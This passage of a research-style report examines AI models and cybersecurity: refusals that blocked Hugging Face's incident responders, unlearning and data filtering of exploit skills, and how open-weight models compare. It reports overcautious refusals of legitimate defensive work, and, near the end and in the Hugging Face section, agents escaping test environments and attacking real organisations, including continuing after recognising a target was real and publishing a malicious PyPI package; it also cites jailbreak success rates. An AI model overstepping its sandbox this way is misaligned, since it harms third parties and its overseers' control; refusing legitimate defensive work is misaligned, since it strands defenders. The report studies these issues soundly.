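CyberDualEval shows that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. Saebo and colleagues added an introduction to 50 of their tasks, in which the user claimed to be a student, a security engineer, a penetration tester or someone testing AI models. Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of the safe requests without an introduction and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one, and it accepted the fewest from the supposed student. GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, refused fewer risky requests when the user claimed to be a student, 20.8% compared with 54.5% without an introduction. The other three models in this test barely changed.

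If a model accepts such statements, it will help liars, but treating them as warning signs penalises honest users for explaining themselves. Vetted access avoids this problem by checking identity outside the conversation. An approved user's explanation could still trigger a filter, but neither study tested this.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents escaped from their test environment and searched Hugging Face's production systems for the test answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off their usual filters for the test.

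OpenAI's later technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI found that in less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts, but did not know at the time who was behind it.

The responders then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, identify stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands and exploit code, which analysing an attack requires. They then ran GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the maker of GLM 5.3, on the company's own machines.

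#### The time lost

Hugging Face says that AI let it do in hours what usually takes days. That compares AI with analysis by hand, so it does not measure how long the refusals delayed the team, and the disclosure gives no figure for that delay.

The refusals delayed Hugging Face's analysis by at most three or four days. The company published its account on Thursday 16 July, saying it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and by then it had run the analysis on GLM 5.2. The delay was probably much shorter, since the team already had the machines and the knowledge to run another model.

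The refusals may not have given the intruder extra time. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places the GLM 5.2 review after the security team had contained the intrusion. A slow investigation can still do harm, because responders who don't know which credentials an intruder took can't be sure they have cancelled them all. But Hugging Face's disclosure does not attribute further damage to the delay.

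Even good analysis would not have settled everything. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the team could not tell the agents' leftover test code from real tools for hiding an intruder, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

#### Vetted access and the providers' replies

OpenAI already had its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the incident, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also reports. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention applying for vetted access, so the company may have applied earlier without success or may never have applied.

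OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes that relaxed some blocks for approved defenders. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, therefore goes too far in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* when she complains that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. But even approved users still met refusals, so it is unclear whether the programmes would have let these particular logs through.

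OpenAI responded by giving Hugging Face access and encouraging other defenders to apply. Its post about the incident does not discuss the blocked requests. Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned but did not name them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was one of them. Neither company's post mentions a reply from any other provider.

#### What the case can support

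People quickly used the incident to argue against guardrails. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security." Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that a team in the middle of an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get the team's account flagged. Hugging Face was more restrained in its own disclosure, saying that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

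Hugging Face did show that filters can block urgent work by a real security team, and that an open-weight model could do that work. It also complained in its disclosure that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". That turned out to be true because the developer had deliberately lowered the safeguards for a test, not because a criminal had jailbroken a hosted model or downloaded an unrestricted one. The case is therefore weak evidence of how easily ordinary attackers get around restrictions.

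Hugging Face was also better prepared than most victims would be. It works with open-weight models every day and had hardware to run one. Switching had the advantage of keeping the attack data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. A small hospital would find this much harder. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body whose post-mortem drew on the responders' account, advises organisations to have an open-weight model approved and tested before an incident, and to rehearse what they would do if a model refused. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, argued for SANS that the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

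The case is weak evidence against removing exploit skills, because the responders did not ask the model to attack anything. A model that lacked only the ability to write exploits might have done what they asked if the developer's filter had not blocked the logs.

### Measuring the damage

To estimate the damage that refusals cause during an intrusion, one needs three quantities:

Extra damage = number of refusals × hours lost per refusal × damage per hour

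Suppose, with invented numbers, that a responder makes 200 requests and the model refuses 5% of them. If each of the ten refusals delays the responder by 15 minutes, the total delay is two and a half hours, enough for an intruder who takes over a machine every half hour to gain five more. If the responder could switch to a second model within a minute of each refusal, the delay would be at most ten minutes and the intruder would probably gain nothing. The delay would also matter much less if the responder had already shut the intruder out.

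The benchmark and the student requests help estimate how often models refuse. The Hugging Face example is a real case, but it doesn't include the number of hours lost. None of the three measures how much more an intruder achieved because a model refused.

A competition like the students' would be a good place to measure it. The organisers could give every team an identical network and the same current model, then randomly divide the teams into four groups. The first would use the public version with its normal filters, the second would have vetted access, the third would have no cyber filters, and the fourth would have the public version plus a tested open-weight model as a fallback. Every team would face the same intruder, perhaps an AI agent confined to the practice network, so that differences between human attackers would not affect the results.

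The organisers would record how long each team took to shut the intruder out, how many machines it lost and what data the intruder copied. For each refusal, they would also note how long the team took to get a usable answer and whether the intruder was still active. The difference in damage between the filtered and unfiltered groups would be the harm caused by blocking. Results from the other two groups would show how much of that harm vetted access or a prepared fallback could prevent.

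Student teams vary greatly in skill, so the organisers would need many teams, or several rounds in which each team tried every version on a new network. In further rounds, human attackers could use the filtered and unfiltered versions while the defenders' tools stayed the same. That would show whether the same filter hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders.

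## Whether attack skills can be removed while defensive skills remain

Removal would do little harm to incident responders and many vulnerability researchers if a developer could remove a model's ability to write exploits without weakening its ability to find and repair flaws. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models and with medical or biological knowledge rather than cyber knowledge. The best evidence about cyber skills comes from a commercial model, Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic left hacking tasks out of its training and published detailed test results.

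### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer needs a classifier, a small program that estimates whether a piece of text belongs to the unwanted subject. The simplest filter discards every document that scores above a threshold. This also discards harmless text, since a long guide to running a network may contain only one paragraph on breaking into it. The filter can also miss short passages in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from those. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

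Token-level filtering screens each token (a word or word fragment) separately. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested two versions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In one, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep biology. They used medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous skills. When they replaced medical tokens with placeholders, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was much weaker, equivalent to using about one thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the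 filtered models did about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the closest of the subjects they wanted to keep, and had no noticeable effect on the others.

They then simulated an attacker who has the weights and trains the missing knowledge back in. For comparison, they used an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes a model's internal representation of unwanted text towards a random pattern. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the 1.8-billion-parameter model filtered with placeholders needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model. The model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

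*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is the best-known study of this kind and covers knowledge useful for biological weapons. Rathi and Radford report its main result, that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters withstood such retraining about ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training. Glarou and Jaggi went further with medical knowledge. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text, but interrupted the training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. It then needed over 20 times as much retraining as a model that relied on filtering alone.

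Some developers already filter the training data of biological models in this way. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. This was easier than filtering code in one respect, because biologists already label genomes by species, while nobody has labelled the world's code by whether it would help an attacker.

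### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so a developer can try it without repeating the most expensive part of training. The main risk is damaging skills the developer wants to keep. Simply training the model to predict hacking text badly also changes the parts of it that handle ordinary security work.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to shield those parts. The method has five steps:

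1. Put about 2,000 harmless questions from sensitive fields to the model and record the lists of numbers that enter some of its late layers. Call each list h.
2. Find the few directions, V, that account for 95% of the variation in these lists.
3. Build a projection, P = I − VVᵀ, which deletes the part of any list that lies along those directions and keeps the rest.
4. Attach a small trainable add-on, D, that receives only the projected list. If W is the layer's original weights, its output changes from Wh to Wh + DPh.
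5. Train the add-on on 800 passages about hacking so that the model predicts them badly.

Training in the last step minimises this quantity, where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token:

Objective = −5 × tanh(L / 5)

The objective falls more and more slowly as the error grows. It is about −1.9 when L is 2 and −4.8 when L is 10, and it never goes below −5. Without such a limit, training could keep increasing the error until it wrecked the model.

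Suppose each list had only two numbers and harmless questions varied only in the first. A request to repair a flaw might be (3, 0), which the projection turns into (0, 0), so the add-on cannot affect it. A request for an exploit might be (3, 2), which becomes (0, 2), so the add-on can disrupt only the part represented by the second number. If most of what the model needs to write an exploit lies in the part shared with repair, the method also preserves the model's ability to write exploits.

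Ronchetti also tested a variant that needs no training and subtracts the main hacking directions from the weights in a single calculation. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and instead redirects the model's internal activity away from the unwanted subject while the model is running.

Both papers measure cyber knowledge with WMDP-Cyber, a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and general knowledge with MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Someone guessing would get about 25% on either test. The last two columns of the table show how much of the score above 25% the model lost.

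| Method | Model | Cyber score | General score | Cyber knowledge lost | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained add-on | Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% to 48.0% | 73.9% to 72.9% | 5% | 2% |
| Trained add-on | Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% to 28.1% | 52.4% to 32.3% | 77% | 73% |
| Direct subtraction | Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% to 31.5% | 52.4% to 41.1% | 52% | 41% |
| Redirection | Zephyr-7B | 43.1% to 26.5% | 58.9% to 58.1% | 92% | 3% |

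On Granite, the trained add-on destroyed nearly as much general knowledge as cyber knowledge. On Qwen, it removed little of either, but it cut the share of hazardous requests the model carried out from 17.9% to 1.5%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and does not erase the facts.

The same model still complied with every harmless request in a held-out set. Compliance does not show that its answers were correct, however, and none of Ronchetti's measures tests programming. Ronchetti also reports that the unlearned knowledge did not return during 100 steps of retraining, whereas a version without the projection needed at most 30 steps to regain half of what it had lost. But the add-on had lowered the score by only about one percentage point, so there was little to regain.

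Redirection has by far the best scores in the table. But because the cyber knowledge is still in the weights, anyone who obtains them can run the model without the redirection. This may be good enough for a developer protecting a hosted model, but it would not protect an open-weight release.

Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, change how a model interprets a request. They train a classifier to recognise requests for unwanted knowledge from the activity in the first two thirds of the model's layers. They then train the model to lower the classifier's estimate:

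Loss = average probability, according to the classifier, that an unwanted request is unwanted

The model comes to represent a question about hacking much as it represents an ordinary one, so it answers without using its knowledge of hacking. On Gemma 2 9B, this sharply reduced accuracy on WMDP-Cyber with negligible loss on text about general computing. Of these results, this is the most encouraging for defenders, because general computing is much closer to their work than the average MMLU subject. But Easley and Farquhar describe unlearning as preventing the harmful expression of knowledge, which leaves open whether the model still has the knowledge.

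Shankar and colleagues found that no method they reviewed makes a model truly forget, and they argue that only true forgetting is an adequate defence when the knowledge is hazardous. They also warn that tests such as WMDP are good at detecting changed behaviour but can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of attack skill. A model might fail a question about a debugging tool and still write a working exploit by trial and error. It might also answer every question correctly without being able to get an exploit running.

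### Token inoculation

Token inoculation keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model but ties its use to a special marker. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) first score each sentence in a specialist text collection by how closely it resembles hands-on dangerous work. They insert the marker before sentences that score above a threshold and continue training the model on the result. They then train the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker precedes the answer and to refuse when it is absent. In normal use, the provider never supplies the marker.

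The detailed results are for biology. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the method cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 79.2% to 17.9% and lowered the average score on biology, virology and non-science subjects from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut accuracy on hazardous questions to 1.9%, but it also made the model refuse harmless questions, which lowered the average score on those subjects to 47.9%.

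Token inoculation did not avoid that problem entirely. In a test of normal service, the model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions and 25.3% of questions about virology. When the provider supplied the marker, the model refused no questions of either kind and got 80.4% of the hazardous ones right. A provider could insert the marker for vetted defenders and serve everyone with one model. This is a form of blocking, and Lee and colleagues assume that attackers do not have the weights.

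Their experiments also suggest that removing hazardous knowledge may make a model worse at judging which questions to refuse. They compared 24 versions of the model with different amounts of correct hazardous knowledge, and those with more of it tended to be better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing related harmless ones. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that their filtered models could still recognise medical text and learn to refuse medical questions, but struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. A model with all its attack knowledge filtered out might likewise recognise that a question is about security but be unable to tell a responder's question from an intruder's. If the developer then trained it to refuse attack requests, defenders could lose access to attack skills and also have more of their legitimate questions refused.

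### Why cyber skills may be harder to separate

Lee and colleagues repeated their method with cyber knowledge. To find hands-on text about attacks, they used a list of words that includes the names of attack tools, but also "printf" and "malloc", two functions that beginners learn in C, and "gdb", a standard tool for finding bugs. The filter marked 34.9% of the sentences in the collection. A developer who deleted such sentences instead of marking them might also remove a good deal of ordinary programming instruction.

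They also had to add 4,173 documents of harmless material from the same field, which they had not needed for biology. They explain that the model otherwise tends to refuse too much, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the dangerous kind. With these documents included, they report a better balance between safety and usefulness than the methods they compared against, on questions about computer security, computer science and general knowledge.

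Exploit writing draws heavily on what any good programmer knows. Turning a crash into control of a program requires understanding how the program arranges its memory, what the compiler did to the code and how to follow the program one instruction at a time. Programmers use the same knowledge to fix crashes. An AI developer can delete every article on exploits from the training data, but the model still needs this programming knowledge to code well.

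A model can also learn by trial and error more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. If an exploit fails, the model gets the result within seconds and can try again, whereas a biologist may wait days for an experiment. This supports Zhuo and colleagues' objection that a capable model can work out attacks that were not in its training data. The filtering results above don't test this, though, because they all come from medicine or biology. An imprecise filter would also do more damage in cybersecurity. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still remove a skill if the developer sets it to discard more text, but here much of that extra text would be useful code.

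### Claude Opus 5

Opus 5 is a case of omission rather than filtering. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvement. It mentions general cleaning and filtering of the training data, but the data presumably still included much material about attacks. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the tests below, so the results measure skill rather than willingness.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
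|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's code engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Of these tests, only the one on open-source programs required the model to find a flaw without any hint of where it was. Anthropic gave the model about 830 starting points in 228 projects. The model got the lowest score for crashing a program through a memory error and the top score for taking over the program's execution. Opus 5 caused at least a crash on almost as many targets as Mythos 5 but completed fewer than a third as many exploits.

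The counts of complete exploits are small, so some of that difference could be due to chance. The Firefox test is stronger evidence about exploits. The model received crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in version 147 of the browser, and had to turn one into an exploit that could read and copy a secret file. It made 250 attempts, without the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. Anthropic takes the partial successes as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. But the test supplied the crashes, so partial success shows progress towards an exploit rather than skill at finding flaws.

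In the Firefox results, Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 almost entirely in the last stage, when it had to finish the exploit. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 attempts and did so in 131 of them, or 60%. Mythos 5 finished 221 of 225, or 98%, and Opus 4.8 only 22 of 172, or 13%.

A model can therefore be about as good as another at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to withhold exploits from the public without restricting the search for flaws. Opus 5 was also excellent at coding, so whatever limited its exploits did not ruin that skill. Anthropic reports large gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, and Opus 5 was comparable to or ahead of Mythos 5 on many general tests.

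The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less encouraging. In a single release, without deliberate cyber training, working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 and complete exploits in the Chrome test rose from 2 to 99, three quarters of Mythos 5's result. If Anthropic is right about the cause, general progress brought back most of the attack skills a developer might have hoped to leave out.

#### Attacks on whole networks

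The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three practice networks, and Anthropic published the results. On a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. It did not complete the attack on the third network, an industrial control system. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had access.

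These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an intruder may rarely need a difficult new exploit. Nobody was defending them, and the model received a starting point and a goal. But Mythos 5 kept a clear lead in the table's multi-stage scenarios, which the security company Irregular designed with simulated employees and defensive monitoring. It is therefore uncertain how far Opus 5 lags in attacks on real networks.

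If the institute's result is the better guide, omission held back browser exploitation, a skill less relevant to the argument about novices. A novice who wants to rob a small company gains more from a model that can work through a poorly maintained network than from one that can exploit a browser. Browser exploits matter more to intelligence services and the best criminal groups, which have their own experts.

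#### Limits of the comparison

Cyber training is not the only possible reason for the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, since they are different models. Anthropic says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Perhaps writing exploits requires more general ability than finding flaws, and Opus 5, as the slightly weaker model, fails at that last stage. The close results on general tests make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they don't rule it out.

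The gap also closed within one release, when Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's cyber evaluations. If Anthropic again left out hacking tasks, leaving them out delayed exploit skill by only that one release. If it included them, Opus 5.5's results don't show that leaving them out would have failed.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and Beam

With Opus 4.7, in April 2026, Anthropic tried to do more than leave tasks out. It wrote that during training it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without lowering its other capabilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the model was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes its cyber ability as similar to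 Opus 4.6's.

Coding could have improved while cyber skill stood still because selective removal worked, or because this release's coding gains happened not to carry over to security. Only a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Besides trying to reduce the model's cyber skill, Anthropic added filters and invited security professionals to apply for verification.

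The case for removal should be stronger for Beam, because Reflection AI published its weights. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering that removed duplicate text, unnecessary personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, but was not aimed at cyber knowledge. Reflection says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

Such general filters probably leave specialist knowledge largely in place. For example, Beam scored 48.5% on a difficult test of molecular biology. The median expert scored below 33% on questions in their own field, according to the test's makers. Beam was also trained extensively in programming and using the command line, which are much of what an attacker needs.

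Reflection relies mainly on safety training to protect against misuse. In the company's tests, which cover many kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so these figures are weak evidence of how well Beam would resist a determined attacker. Reflection rates Beam's effect on cyber offence as "Limited", which it defines as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. A model that is good at attacks can earn that rating if similar models are good at them too. Beam is an example of refusal training in an open-weight model, so it does not show whether filtering out attack knowledge would work.

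### An experiment that would settle it

A developer could answer the question by training four versions of one model that differ only in their exposure to attack material:

| Version | Text about exploits | Practice at hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes |
| Text only | Yes | No |
| Practice only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

All four versions would have the same size, design and amount of training. The developer would replace whatever it left out with ordinary programming text and tasks, so that no version got less practice at coding. It would need to train each version more than once, because two runs of the same recipe can give different results.

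The experiment would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to write exploits, or there would be nothing to remove. Comparing the full and text-only versions costs least, because both can start from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. It would also directly test what Anthropic did with Opus 5. To save money on the other two, a developer could filter only the last part of pretraining, but the models would already have read some attack material by then.

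Every version would attempt three kinds of work, with all refusals and filters switched off:

- **Attack.** The model would write exploits and take over practice networks. Saebo and colleagues already have 86 exploit tasks whose results a program can check.
- **Detection.** The model would find flaws and confirm them, for which the same benchmark offers 190 analysis tasks and 125 proofs of concept with checkable results. It would also have to spot intruders in logs and explain disguised malware.
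- **Repair.** The model would write patches. A patch would count only if it stopped the original attack and close variants of it and the program still worked.

The flaws should be ones that became public after the models' training ended, so that no version could have read the answers.

For each kind of work, the result would be the share of the full model's skill that another version lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model wrote 50 of the 86 exploits and repaired 90 of 100 flaws. If the version with neither text nor practice wrote 10 exploits and repaired 85 flaws, it would have lost 80% of the attack skill and about 6% of the repair skill. A developer could then remove exploit skills from public models without harming most defenders much, although penetration testers would be harmed more. If that version instead repaired only 30 flaws, it would have lost two thirds of its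 repair skill, and Moussouris's objection would apply to much more than the case she described.

The researchers would then give the weakened versions to a team playing the attacker. Some members could search the web for what the model lacked, and others could retrain the model on public exploits. If either method restored most of the lost skill within a few days, removal would stop only attackers who lacked the patience or knowledge to do the same. Defenders could also restore the skill if they could get the weights or let the model search.

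Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show whether general improvements in models restore the removed skills. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that removing cyber skills may become less effective instead. If the gap in exploit writing between the full and weakened versions shrank as model size increased, a developer could use the trend to estimate how many releases the removal would last.

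## What attackers can use instead

In the formula from the first section, an attacker's loss depends partly on A, the value of the best alternative, and C, the cost of switching to it. Both vary by attacker. Novices have little skill, organised criminals attack for money and can buy what they lack, and state groups have experts and large budgets. All of them can use open-weight models, other companies' hosted models, public tools and exploit code, paid services or their own skill.

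An alternative is equally useful to an attacker whether the developer blocked the first model or removed its knowledge. But nearly all the evidence about what attackers do comes from blocked models, where attackers can also try to get the skill out of the model itself with a jailbreak or someone else's account.

### How far open-weight models lag

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

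AISI tested GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model, in two ways. On a set of 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The easiest tasks were within a data analyst's ability, and the hardest usually require ten years' experience in security. The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

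A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill, because closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026. The best illustration is ExploitBench, a test with 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The model receives each vulnerability and its patch, and its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running code of its choice.

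| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, its developer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview, which had appeared two months earlier. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code using any of the 41 flaws tested, while the best closed models did so with an average of 20.

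GLM-5.3 then closed most of the gap in August, if the ExploitBench score reported by its developer, Z.ai, is right. That score, given in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), would put a downloadable model within three points of Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The article also reports that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of writing proofs of concept for known flaws. Z.ai may have run ExploitBench under different conditions from CAISI's, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

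GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the newer model's improvement to further training, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (eWeek). So even if every American developer left hacking tasks out of training, another company could add the skill to an existing model in a couple of months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider on longer attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security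 company Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, the model started from one compromised application, found routes to internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. It still trails the leading models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also notes.

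Irregular found that some of GLM-5.3's other scores partly reflect recall of public code. Researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and tested whether the model could find them. It could often recall the original code, and this contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Closed models do this too. A high score on well-known software may therefore not carry over to a company's private code.

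*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by using flaws with no published explanation or fix. On a scale from 0 to 1, GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 at attacking, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at 0.600, so its skill does not come entirely from memory. Kimi K3 scored 0.519. But the study used only five software environments, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133, far below what its other results would suggest, so the ranking may depend heavily on the tasks and the setup.

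By October, the best open-weight model was about level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies that model as GLM-5.3. Closed models have since moved further ahead. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest practice network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Unlike The Last Ones, that network has fairly strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in.

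The evaluators switched off the closed models' filters for most of these comparisons, which an ordinary attacker can't do. CyberDualEval found that several leading hosted models refused every exploit request while GLM 5.3 refused none, so an open-weight model may already be the best tool for writing exploits that an attacker without special access can use. Restrictions withhold from attackers roughly the gap in capability between that model and an unfiltered closed one. In late 2026 that gap is small for proofs of concept, uncertain for exploits and large for attacks on well-secured networks.

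### What an alternative costs to run

An attacker who wants complete privacy has to run the model on private machines. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in one byte, so its 700 billion parameters take up about 700 gigabytes. The data-centre chips CAISI used included Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. Five H200s would barely hold the parameters, but the standard server has eight, which leaves room for the text the model is processing. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, the server costs $32 an hour, or about $770 a day.

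A company or a criminal group can afford this, but most novices wouldn't pay for it or know how to set it up. They don't need to, because commercial services host the same models. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, cost $1.19. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both always solved.

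The main advantage of private hardware is therefore secrecy. A hosting service can read its customers' requests and close their accounts, but not all services look closely. When Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to attack the Firefox browser, no provider objected, including Z.ai itself. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and an attacker could make the same claim.

The refusals built into these models are a weak barrier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their normal safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's results also suggest that GLM's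 refusals are weak. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals.

Defenders can use these models at the same prices if their employers approve. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the United States places few restrictions on using Chinese models.

### Attacks that need no advanced exploit

An attacker may not need a strong exploit writer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations, with three organisations affected in total.

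In each case, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional network. It was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. The models ran without the filters Anthropic applies for public users.

The fictional practice target had the same name as a real company's web domain. In four runs, Opus 4.7 could not reach the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

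Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's programmers to install a Python package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

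An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It read credentials from a programmers' debug page that the company had left public. It also used SQL injection, an old technique that involves inserting database commands into an ordinary input. It stopped after inferring that the company was real.

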